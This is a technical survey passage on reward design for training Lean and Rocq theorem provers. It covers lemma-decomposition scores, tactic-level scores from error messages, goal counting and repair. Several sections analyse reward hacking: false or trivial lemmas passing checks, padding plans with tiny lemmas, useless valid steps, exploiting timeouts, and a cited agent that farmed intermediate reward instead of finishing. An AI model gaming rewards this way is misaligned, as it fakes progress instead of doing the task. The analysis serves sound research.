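**Judging the hardest lemma.** The last row of the table is the most awkward case, because both lemmas are relevant and the split is mathematically sensible. Rewarding the share of lemmas proved gives the attempt 0.5 for a line of algebra, even though all the difficulty lies in the other lemma. ProD-RL's product does better. If *V* puts the algebra at 99% and the remaining lemma at 2%, the split gets a weight of about 0.02. That weight is more informative when compared with the chance of proving the theorem directly. If that chance is also 2%, the split has not helped. Such scores depend on estimates for lemmas that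 nobody has proved yet, and ByteDance Seed's *Seed Prover 1.5* likewise uses a scoring model to estimate whether a split makes the problem easier.

### Crediting a split only when the whole proof works

A designer can give no credit for failed attempts and still learn which parts of an attempt were good. *DecompRL* (Decugis, Gloeckle and colleagues, 2026) does this for programming problems. Its model splits a program into functions, writes several versions of each, and tests combinations of them. Only a combination that passes every test earns a reward.

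Suppose a program needs three functions and the model gets each one right 20% of the time. A single program then works 0.8% of the time. If the model writes eight versions of each function, there is a 58% chance that at least one version of each works, and testing all 512 combinations would find a working program. The reward is no longer rare, even though failed programs still earn nothing.

To assign credit to a particular version, the method compares the results of all combinations with the results of those that leave it out. Take two functions, A and B, with two versions each, and suppose only the combination A₁B₁ works. Using plain averages, the overall success rate is 0.25. Without A₁ it is 0, so A₁ gets an advantage of 0.25. Without A₂ it is 0.5, so A₂ gets −0.25. (Decugis and colleagues replace the average with a function that lies between the average and the maximum, which puts more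 emphasis on finding at least one solution.)

Their approach helped only with a large token budget. With 5,000 tokens per problem, their 7-billion-parameter model solved 18% of a coding benchmark, compared with 29% for one trained with GRPO. With 500,000 tokens it solved 48%, compared with 44% for GRPO and 46% for the best of the other methods.

This approach should work even better in Lean. Two functions can each look right and still not fit together, because the model describes them in ordinary language. A Lean lemma states exactly what the rest of the proof may assume, so any proof of it that Lean accepts can be used. With three lemmas and eight attempts at each, Lean has to check 24 lemma proofs and the main argument, rather than 512 combinations.

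The drawback of rewarding only complete success is that it can discourage a prover from splitting a proof into lemmas, since each extra lemma is another chance to fail. If each lemma has a 90% chance of success, a split into six has only a 53% chance of working at the first attempt. Decugis and colleagues' model learned to use fewer functions during training, even though the models that split problems into more parts did best when given many attempts. Such a reward may therefore teach a prover to avoid the splits that would help it most on hard theorems, unless it gets enough attempts at each lemma.

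*Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (2026) measures a plan's usefulness more directly for Lean. It runs *N* new proof searches with the same plan and counts the *M* that succeed. The score depends on the success rate *M*/*N* and the average length of the proofs found. A separate penalty encourages each level of the plan to be a compressed version of the one below. Adding the trivial lemma *n* + 0 = *n* to the plan would not raise the success rate and could increase the penalty.

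This measurement takes *N* searches for every plan, and a high success rate may just mean that the theorem was easy. Subtracting the success rate without a plan would correct for that but would take even more searches. If the prover can't prove a theorem with any of its plans, every plan has a success rate of 0, so the reward still doesn't distinguish between failures.

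## Scoring a plan before its lemmas are proved

A model can write a good plan for a proof but be unable to prove any of its lemmas. A reward for proved lemmas gives such a plan no credit, and it can't be calculated until the prover has attempted every lemma. A designer can instead score the plan using only the lemma statements and how they fit together. This takes far less computation and distinguishes between unfinished proofs, but it rewards the model even though it hasn't yet proved any of the lemmas.

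*Goedel-Code-Prover* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) uses a score like this to train an 8-billion-parameter model that verifies programs in Lean. For each theorem, the model has to prove that whenever a program's input meets a stated condition, its output meets another. In the paper's main example, the program takes a list in which one integer occurs once and every other integer occurs twice, and has to return the integer that occurs once. A plan consists of several lemmas, with `sorry` in place of their proofs, and a proof of the theorem from those lemmas.

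### How Goedel-Code-Prover calculates the score

A plan must pass two checks. First, Lean must accept the proof of the theorem from the lemmas, and that proof must refer to every lemma. Second, a testing program tries up to 1,000 random inputs in each lemma and must find no counterexample. Let *v* be 1 if the plan passes both checks and 0 otherwise.

The rest of the score measures how much simpler the lemmas are than the theorem. The size *d* of a statement is the number of operators in it, counting logical ones such as "and" and "for all" as well as program operations such as taking the length of a list. For a theorem *G* and lemmas *L*₁ to *L*ₖ, the combined size of the lemmas is

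$$\bar d=T\,\ln\sum_{i=1}^{k}e^{d(L_i)/T}$$

and the score is

$$S=v\cdot\max\left(1-\frac{\bar d}{d(G)},\,0\right)$$

The constant *T* controls how much the smaller lemmas count. When *T* is small, the combined size is close to the size of the largest lemma. Li and colleagues chose this formula over the plain maximum because simplifying one of two equally large lemmas leaves the maximum unchanged.

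In the example, the theorem has size 18. One lemma, of size 7, says that filtering the list for the unique integer leaves a single element. The other, of size 8, says that every other integer appears exactly twice. The paper doesn't state *T*, but with *T* = 1 the combined size is ln(*e*⁷ + *e*⁸), or about 8.31, and the score is 1 − 8.31/18, or about 0.54. With *T* = 5 it would be 0.39. Other plans for a theorem of size 18 would score as follows with *T* = 1, if they passed both checks:

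| Plan | Combined size | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Lemmas of size 7 and 8 | 8.31 | 0.54 |
| Lemmas of size 3 and 17 | 17.00 | 0.06 |
| One lemma that restates the theorem | 18.00 | 0 |
| 32 lemmas of size 3 | 6.47 | 0.64 |

An uneven split like the one in the second row can earn half credit when the reward is the share of lemmas proved. Under this score it earns almost nothing, provided that size is a fair measure of difficulty.

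### Why a plan must pass both checks

Without the implication check, the highest-scoring plan would be a list of short, irrelevant lemmas. The check prevents this by requiring a proof of the theorem from the lemmas that Lean accepts. If that proof relies only on trivial lemmas like *n* + 0 = *n*, the model has essentially proved the theorem and deserves the reward.

The implication check creates a different problem, because a false lemma can imply anything. Li and colleagues give the example of a lemma claiming that a list is empty and also has a length greater than 0. Lean would accept a plan based on this contradiction. The lemma is also short, with about five operators, so it would score 0.72, compared with 0.54 for the honest plan. Training on the implication check and the size measure alone would therefore strongly reward false lemmas. Random testing rejects this lemma on the first list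 it tries.

Both checks reject many plans:

| Test set | Splitting steps that fail the implication check | Runs with a lemma that fails random testing |
|---|---|---|
| Verina (189 introductory programs) | 59.4% | 46.4% |
| Clever (161 programs) | 44.9% | 31.8% |
| AlgoVeri (77 classical algorithms) | 52.8% | 32.6% |

The two columns aren't directly comparable, because one run can contain up to 128 splitting steps. A failure rate of 46.4% per run could mean that only a small share of the individual lemmas are false. Even so, failures in a third to a half of runs are too many to ignore. Random testing also found counterexamples to 47 of the 427 benchmark theorems themselves, so those theorems can't be proved.

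In Seed-Prover 1.5, ByteDance Seed uses a language model to try to disprove each lemma in ordinary mathematical language, and a plan gets a reward of −1 if the model judges even one lemma false. This method can check statements that are hard to test by plugging in values, such as claims about all polynomials. But the model has to account for Lean's conventions. Lean defines 1/0 as 0 and, for natural numbers, 2 − 3 as 0, so a lemma that a mathematician would accept can be false in Lean. Random testing catches such errors well because 0 is an easy value to try.

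### Where the size measure applies

Counting operators works better for programs than for mathematics. The previous section gave a good plan for proving that 6 divides *n*³ − *n*, using the lemmas that 2 divides *n*³ − *n* and that 3 divides *n*³ − *n*. Each lemma has as many operators as the theorem. The plan therefore scores 0, because the lemmas' combined size is larger than the theorem's.

Li and colleagues found the same thing when they applied the size measure to 32 theorems that already had human-written helper lemmas. It was positive for 9 of the 14 theorems about program correctness, including 0.50 for a proof that merge sort produces a sorted list. It was zero for all 18 theorems on other subjects, ten of which were in pure mathematics, such as Lagrange's theorem on the sizes of subgroups. They explain that a program's specification often unfolds into many operations, and a useful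 lemma isolates one of them. In pure mathematics, a short theorem may depend on lemmas that take longer to state. A prover trained on this score in pure mathematics would get no reward for plans like those people use.

### Does a high score mean that the lemmas have proofs?

The main evidence that it does comes from Verina. Li and colleagues compared an unnormalized version of the score, in which lower is better, with whether the prover went on to verify each program. The AUROC was 0.903, which means that a randomly chosen verified program has a lower raw score than a randomly chosen unverified one about 90% of the time.

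The association is strong, but it is measured across different programs, and the raw score doesn't adjust for the size of the theorem. Long specifications tend to produce large lemmas and are also harder to prove, so the raw score could do well just by tracking how hard each program is. In training, GRPO uses the score to choose among eight plans for the same theorem, and a score that separates easy programs from hard ones very well might still be poor at distinguishing between those plans.

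The training results are less impressive. In a single run, reinforcement learning raised the supervised model's success rate by only 1.1 to 3.2 percentage points, or at most about 14 of the 427 programs. The supervised model is not a clean baseline for judging the score, because its example plans had already passed the implication check and had scores above zero, so the score may have contributed more than this gain. But during reinforcement learning the model also trained on accepted proofs of lemmas, including some written by stronger models, so part of the gain may have nothing to do with the score.

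Splitting the theorem helps regardless of the reward. GPT-OSS-120B, a general-purpose model with no training on this task, verified 20.1% of Verina programs when it wrote whole proofs and 44.9% when it used the same plan-and-prove search. The full trained system verified 62.0% of all 427 programs, compared with 23.8% for the best baseline, but the systems didn't use equal amounts of computation.

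Li and colleagues also swapped the models that write the plans and prove the lemmas:

| Writes the plans | Proves the lemmas | Verina programs verified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Pro | Gemini-3-Flash | 54.4% |
| Trained 8B model | Gemini-3-Flash | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.2-Pro | Trained 8B model | 59.2% |
| Trained 8B model | Trained 8B model | 68.7% |

With either prover, the trained model's plans led to more finished proofs than GPT-5.2-Pro's did. This is good evidence that the model didn't just learn to write plans that score well, though most of its skill could come from the supervised examples.

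A better test of a score is whether it picks the right plan for a given theorem. *Planning to Hammer* (Zhang, Di and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Rocq with a system called Quarry. A language model proposes up to eight plans, Rocq checks that the lemmas in each imply the theorem, and Quarry commits to the plan whose hardest lemma has the lowest estimated difficulty. It estimates difficulty from 28 simple features, such as the length of the goal and the number of hypotheses. Zhang and colleagues set the weights by comparing successful and failed plans for the same goal. They use the score only to rank plans, not to train the model that writes them.

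| How Quarry ranks the plans | Mixed Rocq projects (100 theorems) | Graph theory (100) | Translated Rust programs (58) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ranking | 51% | 49% | 12% |
| Hardest lemma, using only the text of its statement | 49% | 51% | 9% |
| Average over lemmas, all features | 50% | 49% | 10% |
| Sum over lemmas, all features | 53% | 51% | 14% |
| Hardest lemma, all features | 55% | 52% | 16% |

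The full ranking led to nine more proofs out of 258 theorems than no ranking, which is a small gain. Averaging over the lemmas helped least, which makes sense because an average can hide one impossible lemma among several easy ones. This supports Li and colleagues' decision to give the largest lemma the most weight. Their operator count may be a weaker choice, since ranking by features of the statement alone did worse than no ranking on two of the three test sets. Quarry's better features come from the proof state after Rocq has moved the variables and hypotheses out of the goal.

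### How a plan could score well without helping

The three weaknesses below follow from how Goedel-Code-Prover calculates its score. Li and colleagues don't report that their model learned to exploit any of them.

**Random testing can miss false lemmas whose counterexamples are rare.** If a lemma fails on one in every 1,000 random inputs, 1,000 tests have a 37% chance of finding no counterexample. If it fails on one in 10,000, the chance is 90%. In an extreme case, George Pólya conjectured that, for every *n* above 1, at least half of the whole numbers up to *n* have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. The smallest counterexample is 906,150,257. *Learning to Disprove* (2026), which cites the 1958 disproof of this conjecture, is about using language models to generate formal counterexamples. Such a model could try inputs that random testing would rarely reach.

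A lemma's hypotheses make the problem worse. A lemma that assumes the example program's input condition can only fail on lists in which one integer occurs once and all the others occur twice. Most random lists don't meet this condition, so they can't show that the lemma is false. One-element lists always meet it, so most of the useful tests may use very short lists.

If a model can add its own definitions to a plan, it can hide the theorem's difficulty inside one. For example, it could define `AllCorrect` to mean that the program is correct on every valid input, then propose the single lemma `AllCorrect`, which is exactly as hard to prove as the theorem. The theorem still follows from the lemma in one line, random testing finds nothing wrong because the lemma is true, and the lemma's statement contains almost no operators.

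A designer can prevent this by banning new definitions or by counting the operators inside them. The count of 18 in the example includes operators from inside the program's specification, so the counter must already look inside some definitions. But it treats `filterlist`, a function defined in the program, as a single operator, however complicated its code is. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in Quarry, which doesn't unfold definitions when it estimates difficulty because that would take too long. A short statement can also be hard to prove even when its definitions are simple, as with Fermat's Last Theorem.

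The score can favor a plan with many tiny lemmas even when the prover is less likely to finish it. With *T* = 1, doubling the number of equally large lemmas adds only about 0.7 to their combined size, so in the earlier table, 32 lemmas of size 3 score higher than two lemmas of size 7 and 8. If the prover has a 95% chance of proving each tiny lemma, independently, it has a 19% chance of proving all 32. With an 80% chance of proving each larger lemma, it has a 64% chance of proving both. Li and colleagues cap the search at 32 open lemmas, which limits the problem but doesn't change the score. ByteDance Seed's reward favors splitting more strongly, because a plan with fewer than three lemmas always gets −1, even if the theorem splits naturally into two.

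### When training weakens the score

A score can predict provability well at first and become less reliable as a model trains on it. Suppose the score rewards short lemmas. Before training, a model that writes short lemmas has usually found a real simplification. Training then reinforces any method of shortening lemmas, including methods that don't make them easier to prove.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of high-scoring plans are sound and the prover can finish 80% of those. The other 10% contain a false lemma that random testing missed, so the prover can finish none of them, and it finishes 72% of high-scoring plans overall. If the flawed plans score 0.72 and the sound ones 0.54, training makes the flawed ones more common. Once they make up half of these plans, the average score has risen from 0.56 to 0.63, but the prover finishes only 40% of the plans.

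GRPO adds to the pressure by enlarging small score differences within a group of plans. If seven of eight plans score 0.54 and the eighth scores 0.59 because it uses one operator fewer in each lemma, training reinforces the eighth as strongly as if it had been the only plan to pass the checks. The AUROC reflects large differences between programs, but training can depend on differences of one or two operators, where the score is probably least reliable.

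The average raw score improved by about a third on Verina and a quarter on Clever during Li and colleagues' training. They don't report separate AUROCs for Verina from before and after reinforcement learning, only a single value, so it's unclear whether the score became less reliable. Reinforcement learning lasted only 100 steps, which may have been too short for the model to find the score's weaknesses.

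If a false lemma gets through, the kernel still won't accept a proof that relies on it, so the damage is wasted effort. Some systems try to limit this waste during the search. Seed-Prover 1.5 tries to disprove lemmas as well as prove them, and rewrites the plan if it disproves one. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) prompts the model to give up on a lemma that it finds unprovable or that keeps leading back to itself. *Goedel-Architect* uses failed lemmas to revise the whole plan instead of splitting them further, which can waste time on a dead end.

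These measures don't correct the reward for a flawed plan during training. Goedel-Code-Prover's training loop already tries to prove the lemmas after scoring each plan, so a designer could use the results to check whether plans with the same score still lead to proofs as often as before. The designer could also re-estimate difficulty from recent successes and failures, much as Quarry does, although a lemma that nobody has proved may be false or just too hard for the current prover.

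## Rewarding individual tactics from the proof assistant's messages

A lemma may take dozens of tactics to prove, so a reward for proved lemmas doesn't show which tactic went wrong when a proof fails. Lean's elaborator logs where errors occur, so a training program can score every tactic in a failed proof with almost no extra computation and without a second model. But these scores measure only whether a tactic was valid, and a valid tactic may not bring the proof any closer to completion.

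### From error messages to scores

Ji and colleagues give an example of the record that Lean produces, which contains each tactic's start and end positions in the text and the proof state before and after it. Errors arrive separately, as messages attached to a line, so the program has to match them to tactics. It also has to decide what counts as one tactic, since in this example the single command `rw [h]` appears as two entries, one inside the other.

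Kim and Yun turn this information into a score for each tactic. If Lean accepts the whole proof, every tactic scores 1. If the proof fails, each tactic before the first error scores −0.05, and the tactic with the error and all later ones each score −0.1.

Suppose a model tries to prove the theorem from the first section, "*a* and (*b* and *a*)", but makes a mistake at the fourth tactic. The goal there is `b`, and the model uses `ha`, which is a proof of `a`:

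| Tactic | Lean's message | Score |
|---|---|---|
| `apply And.intro` | None | −0.05 |
| `exact ha` | None | −0.05 |
| `apply And.intro` | None | −0.05 |
| `exact ha` | Type mismatch: `ha` proves `a`, but the goal is `b` | −0.1 |
| `exact hb` | None, because Lean never ran it | −0.1 |

Kim and Yun call the treatment of later tactics first-error propagation. They use it because a language model writes from left to right, so after the first error it is continuing a broken proof. The last row also shows a practical reason, which is that Lean usually abandons a block of tactics when one fails, so a later tactic may have no error message only because Lean didn't reach it.

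The rule can penalize correct tactics when a proof consists of separate lemmas. In the earlier proof that 6 divides *n*³ − *n*, suppose the model's proof of `h2` is wrong and its proof of `h3` is right. Lean can report the error in `h2`, carry on and find nothing wrong with `h3`. Every tactic in the proof of `h3` still scores −0.1 because `h3` comes after `h2`.

### From scores to advantages

For each theorem, Kim and Yun sample four attempts. They subtract the group's success rate from each tactic's score, which gives what they call the process advantage. If one attempt succeeds, the success rate is 0.25 and the process advantages are:

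$$\begin{aligned}
\text{tactic in the accepted proof:}&\quad 1-0.25=0.75\\
\text{tactic before the first error:}&\quad -0.05-0.25=-0.30\\
\text{tactic from the first error on:}&\quad -0.1-0.25=-0.35
\end{aligned}$$

The subtraction makes failures cost more on theorems that the model usually proves. If all four attempts succeed, every process advantage is 0.

The program adds the process advantage to GRPO's ordinary advantage, but only at the first token of each tactic. That token is usually part of a keyword such as `intro` or `apply`, which determines what kind of step follows. In this group, the ordinary advantage is 1.73 for the accepted proof and −0.58 for each failure, so the totals at the first tokens are:

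| Tactic | Ordinary GRPO | With process advantage |
|---|---|---|
| In the accepted proof | 1.73 | 2.48 |
| Before the first error | −0.58 | −0.88 |
| From the first error on | −0.58 | −0.93 |

A sound tactic in a failed proof therefore receives no reward. Training discourages its first token more than ordinary GRPO would, and almost as much as it discourages the first token of the tactic that made the proof fail.

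The scores matter most when all four attempts fail. GRPO's ordinary advantages are then 0, while the process advantages are −0.05 and −0.1, so the model still learns something. But the updates all discourage what the model tried, and they are small because GRPO does not divide the scores by the standard deviation.

### Results on miniF2F and ProofNet

Kim and Yun applied the method to STP-Lean, the 7-billion-parameter prover from the STP self-play project, using 10,000 training statements and less than a day on four graphics processors. With 32 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 57.1 ± 0.8% of miniF2F, compared with 55.7 ± 1% after training on the outcome reward alone. The difference is about three of the test set's 244 problems, and the two ranges overlap. The other results were mixed:

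| Training | miniF2F pass@64 | ProofNet pass@32 | ProofNet pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.7 ± 0.2% | 17.2 ± 0% | 19.1 ± 0.4% |
| Outcome reward only | 57.9 ± 0.5% | 17.4 ± 0.6% | 19.0 ± 0.3% |
| Tactic scores only | 56.8 ± 0.6% | 18.3 ± 0% | 17.9 ± 0.8% |
| Both | 59.2 ± 0.5% | 18.6 ± 0.3% | 19.0 ± 0.3% |

On a second model, a version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, the combination beat the outcome reward in all four comparisons, by 0.4 to 1.0 points. This consistency is better evidence than any single result. The ± figures are standard deviations, but they appear to come from repeated tests of one trained model, so they probably understate the variation between training runs.

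Kim and Yun attribute the weaker results from tactic scores alone to the lack of an overall objective, which they say made the model settle too early. But those scores did depend on the outcome, since every tactic in an accepted proof scored 1 and every tactic in a failed proof scored less than 0. They did not test a reward for valid tactics that was independent of whether the proof succeeded.

### Does it help to know where the error is?

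Kim and Yun also changed one part of the method at a time. The standard deviations in these tests were between 0 and 1 point:

| Version | miniF2F pass@32 | miniF2F pass@64 | ProofNet pass@32 | ProofNet pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 57.1% | 59.2% | 18.6% | 19.0% |
| No first-error propagation | 56.4% | 58.2% | 17.4% | 18.3% |
| Success rate not subtracted | 56.7% | 57.4% | 17.9% | 18.3% |
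| −0.1 for every tactic in a failed proof | 57.7% | 58.7% | 17.6% | 18.1% |
| Process advantage on every token | 56.3% | 57.8% | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| Process advantage on last token | 56.7% | 57.5% | 17.2% | 17.7% |

They conclude that all the parts are needed, but the fourth row casts doubt on the need for the most important one, the error messages. In that version, every tactic in a failed proof scores −0.1, so the error messages don't affect the scores. The program needs only the position where each tactic starts and the result for the whole proof. This version still beat the outcome reward on miniF2F, by 2.0 points at 32 attempts and 0.8 at 64. Most of the gain on miniF2F may therefore come from giving the outcome extra weight at the start of each tactic, and little from locating the error.

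Scoring the tactics before the first error differently from the others raised the ProofNet result by about one percentage point, or two of the 186 problems. Making the difference larger, by giving −0.5 to every tactic from the first error on, left the miniF2F results almost unchanged and slightly lowered the ProofNet results.

Putting the process advantage on the first token gave the best results throughout, which fits the idea that the choice of tactic matters more than its details. But Kim and Yun compared about a dozen versions on the same test sets, and most of the differences are small, so part of the best version's lead is probably due to luck.

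### Valid steps that lead nowhere

Kim and Yun describe one failure in detail. Problem 1 of the 2019 IMO asks for all functions *f* from the integers to the integers that satisfy

$$f(2a)+2f(b)=f(f(a+b))\quad\text{for all integers }a,b$$

The solutions are *f*(*x*) = 0 and *f*(*x*) = 2*x* + *c* for any constant *c*. The trained model introduced the equation as a hypothesis `h` and wrote out nine special cases, from `h 0 0` to `h 2 2`. It then simplified them and called `omega`, the tactic for integer arithmetic. `omega` failed because it can't handle an unknown function and a goal that covers every integer.

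The call to `omega` scores −0.1, and the fourteen tactics before it score −0.05 each. Those fourteen contain no mistakes, but they are useless because nine facts about particular numbers can't prove a claim about all integers.

A correct proof also starts with special cases. Setting *a* = 0 and replacing *b* with *b* + 1 gives the first equation below, and setting *a* = 1 gives the second:

$$\begin{aligned}
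f(0)+2f(b+1)&=f(f(b+1))\\
f(2)+2f(b)&=f(f(b+1))
\end{aligned}$$

The right-hand sides are equal, so *f*(*b* + 1) − *f*(*b*) is always half of *f*(2) − *f*(0). Since the function changes by the same amount at every step, its graph is a straight line, and the rest of the proof is routine. In Lean, these two special cases would be `h 0 (b+1)` and `h 1 b`. They look much like `h 0 0`, and Lean accepts all three, so they all get the same score in a failed proof. Only an accepted proof could show the model which ones are useful, so the model can't learn this from a theorem it never proves.

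The scores might even encourage this behaviour. In a failed proof, a safe but useless step lowers the score by 0.05, while a bold step that causes an error lowers it by 0.1 and also reduces the score of every later step. On hard theorems, a model could learn to postpone the difficult step. Kim and Yun don't report this, but an AI video-editing system in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) did something similar. After about 30 updates, its reward for good intermediate steps kept rising while its outcome reward fell. The model kept gathering evidence and often stopped before producing a final result. Phasing out the reward for intermediate steps between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem, but the average score was only slightly higher than with the outcome reward alone (0.568 versus 0.559).

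### The argument from potential-based shaping

Kim and Yun relate their scores to potential-based shaping, which leaves the best behaviour unchanged if the potential depends only on the state. Their ideal potential is the chance of completing the proof from the current state. They assume that only an error can ruin a proof, so this chance never falls after a valid tactic and drops to zero at the first error.

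This assumption fails in the IMO attempt, where none of the nine special cases made a proof more likely. A valid tactic can also ruin a proof, as `generalize 3 = x` did in the first section.

In practice, the method doesn't estimate the chance of success. Kim and Yun instead show that a potential can be built from any attempt's scores after the attempt has ended. They set the potential to 0 at the end and work backwards, where *r*ₜ is the score of the tactic that leads from state *s*ₜ to the next state:

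$$\Phi(s_t)=\Phi(s_{t+1})-r_t$$

This works for any list of scores, so it gives no reason to prefer these scores to others. It also gives the same state different potentials. For example, the faulty proof in the first table and the correct proof of the same theorem reach the same state after two tactics. The correct proof has three tactics left, each with a score of 1, so the potential is −3. The faulty proof's remaining scores are −0.05, −0.1 and −0.1, so the potential is 0.25.

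The starting potential also differs, at −5 for the correct proof and 0.35 for the faulty one. The guarantee requires these values to cancel when training compares the two attempts, but they don't because they are unequal. The argument can therefore only help to interpret the scores, as Kim and Yun acknowledge.

The shaping theorem is also about an attempt's total reward, but this method uses each tactic's score separately. Kim and Yun tried a version in which a tactic's advantage also reflected the scores of later tactics. This version made training less stable and scored 55.3 ± 0.4% on miniF2F at 32 attempts, about the same as the outcome reward alone.

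### Counting open goals

A designer could try to rule out useless steps by measuring progress as well as validity. *Local Look-Ahead Guidance via Verifier-in-the-Loop for Automated Theorem Proving* (Rajaee, Pratik and colleagues, 2025) does this by counting open goals. Its method, LeanListener, trains an existing stepwise prover, ReProver, on proof states taken from human-written proofs. At each state the model proposes eight tactics, Lean tries each one, and GRPO compares them with one another, so the model can learn from a state without completing a proof.

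An invalid tactic earns 0. If a valid tactic changes the number of open goals from *g* to *g′*, it earns

$$2\ln\bigl(1+e^{(g-g')/2}\bigr)$$

| Effect of the tactic | Reward |
|---|---|
| Lean rejects it | 0 |
| Adds two goals | 0.63 |
| Adds one goal | 0.95 |
| Leaves the number unchanged | 1.39 |
| Closes one goal | 1.95 |

This reward undervalues tactics that add goals, but many proofs have to add goals before they can close any. To prove that *n*² + *n* is even, a prover might treat even and odd *n* separately, which turns one goal into two easier ones. This useful step earns 0.95, while copying a hypothesis under a new name achieves nothing and earns 1.39. The tactic `generalize 3 = x` also earns 1.39, even though it makes the goal impossible to prove. Induction is undervalued too, because it replaces one goal with a base case and an inductive step.

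Whether GRPO reinforces the case split depends on the other proposals. Suppose one of the eight tactics is the split and each of the others is either invalid or valid but useless. If at least three are invalid, the split's reward is above the average and training reinforces it; otherwise, training discourages it. Training could therefore start to discourage useful splits as the model gets better at writing valid tactics.

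LeanListener raised the share of valid tactics among the eight proposals from 40.8% to 51.0%, but the share of test theorems proved rose only from 52.8% to 53.2%. The clearest practical benefit was speed, since LeanListener needed up to 20% less time to prove the same number of theorems.

Rajaee and colleagues also trained the model to prefer valid tactics to invalid ones without counting goals. The share of valid tactics rose to 44.8%, but the share of theorems proved fell to 50.9%. They suspect that the model learned to write longer tactics that weren't necessarily useful.

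The LeanListener paper credits its better result partly to the goal count, but LeanListener also used a different training algorithm, and the paper doesn't report a run that combined GRPO with a reward for validity alone. Ji and colleagues tried a similar bonus, and it didn't help.

LeanListener's reward also looks only one step ahead. LeanListener failed on only one of the theorems that ReProver could prove in a single step, but on more of those that took several steps. Rajaee and colleagues suggest looking further ahead, which would reward a case split for the goals it makes easy to close.

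### Do negative scores favour short failures?

Kim and Yun's scores for failed proofs are all negative, so a model can't earn reward by adding valid tactics to a proof that fails. If each valid tactic earned 0.05 instead of losing 0.05, the nine special cases in the IMO attempt would have earned 0.45, and further cases would have earned more.

Positive credit has caused this kind of padding in ordinary mathematical writing. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, used a learned model to find the first error in a wrong solution and rewarded the text before it. They had good reason to value that text, because on 8 of 30 competition problems, the model solving the problems failed in all 32 attempts but found a correct answer when it restarted from the sound part of a failed attempt.

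But when they rewarded all the text before the error, the model began splitting its reasoning into many tiny steps. Splitting a long step that contains an error moves most of its text into correct steps that earn credit. Withholding credit from a stretch of text just before the error greatly reduced the splitting. With this change, the method beat GRPO by 1.4 to 1.9 points on average across eight test sets.

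For the same reason, *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), which trains AI agents that work through a command line, gives no positive credit in one part of its reward. That part only penalizes pointless steps, such as running the same command three times in a row.

Negative scores could have the opposite effect and teach a model to give up early. In the IMO attempt, the scores up to and including `omega` add up to −0.8. An attempt that stopped after one valid tactic would total only −0.05. If training maximized this total, the best response to a theorem the model can't prove would be to stop almost immediately.

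Kim and Yun's method doesn't add up the scores, so the incentive to end the proof is weaker. Each penalty lowers the probability of starting that tactic at that point. The model can instead start a different tactic or end the proof, and there is still some pressure to end it because ending has no tactic penalty. However, the method also divides each attempt's contribution to the update by its length, so each penalty has less effect in a long failed proof than in a short one.

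The model's average response length stayed about the same during training, so there is no sign that it learned to give up. But that average combines accepted and failed proofs, so it could hide a change in the failed ones. A designer could check by tracking the length of failed proofs separately.

A model can also reduce the number of penalties by packing more into each step. In *Stop Summation* (2025), a model trained on scores for each reasoning step learned to write its whole solution as a single step, because the score adjustment penalized solutions with more steps. *ScalePRM* (2025) found that models split their solutions into too many steps or merged them into one, depending on how the reward combined the step scores with the final result.

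In Lean, a model could merge steps by replacing a sequence of tactics with one call to a powerful automated tactic such as `simp`. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026), a model had to write Lean proofs for logic problems. Few of its proofs passed, and those that did typically consisted of one such call. Scoring individual tactics adds little when a proof has only one, though this result isn't evidence that the model was avoiding penalties.

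Kim and Yun create another loophole by scoring every tactic in an attempt 0 if Lean takes more than 15 seconds to check it. When all four attempts fail, a slow failure does better than a fast one, so a model could benefit from writing tactics that run until the time limit. Scoring each tactic in a timed-out attempt −0.1 would remove that advantage.

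## Rewarding repair after a failed attempt

Kim and Yun turn Lean's error messages into scores for individual tactics. A training program can also show the messages to the model and let it try again. In an example from Ji and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter prover has to show that a nonzero rational number *y* times an irrational number is irrational. Its first proof converts the hypothesis *y* ≠ 0 into a statement about real numbers, then passes it to a library lemma that requires the original version. Lean reports a type mismatch. The model's second proof uses the original hypothesis, and Lean accepts it.

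General-purpose models can repair failed proofs without special training. *Solving Formal Math Problems by Decomposition and Iterative Reflection* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes Delta Prover, which returns Lean's errors to Gemini 2.5 Pro and splits a theorem into parts if repair fails. It solved 95.9% of miniF2F. Developers can also train a model to repair proofs. *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (2026) does this using worked examples made up of failed proofs, explanations of the errors and corrected proofs.

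Reinforcement learning needs a reward for the whole dialogue, meaning the series of proofs and error messages. Suppose the first proof has *E*₁ errors, the last one has *E*_T, and *c* is a small constant such as 0.1. A designer has three main choices:

| Reward | Amount |
|---|---|
| Outcome only | 1 if Lean accepts a proof, 0 if not |
| Fewer errors | Outcome − *c* · *E*_T |
| Improvement | Outcome + *c* · (*E*₁ − *E*_T) |

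### Rewarding only the outcome

Ji and colleagues reward little besides the outcome. They first teach the model the dialogue format with about 7,000 examples, more than half of which contain a failed proof and a correction by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. During reinforcement learning, the model writes 24 responses per theorem and can revise its proof once in each. In the reward, success or failure counts for about 1 and correct formatting for about 0.2.

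Failed responses can still earn the format reward, so it could dominate when every response fails. But Ji and colleagues use DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups in which all the responses succeed or all fail. They also leave Lean's error messages out of the training loss so that the model doesn't learn to write them.

The results on miniF2F, with 32 attempts per problem, depend on the starting model:

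| Training | Kimina-Prover | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1% | 75.6% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 65.5% | 75.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with repair | 68.4% | 76.6% |
| Same model, first drafts only | 64.7% | 75.4% |

The last row shows that training with repair didn't produce better first attempts than ordinary reinforcement learning. Its advantage comes entirely from the second attempt. On the DeepSeek model, that advantage is only two or three problems.

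Repair gives the model an extra attempt, which could explain some of the gain. But the original Kimina model solves 67.2% of problems with 128 attempts, while the repair-trained model reaches 68.4% with at most 64 proofs. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* offers a fairer comparison because it counts tool calls towards a total budget of 32. Feedback from Lean still raised its miniF2F score from 84.4% to 90.2%.

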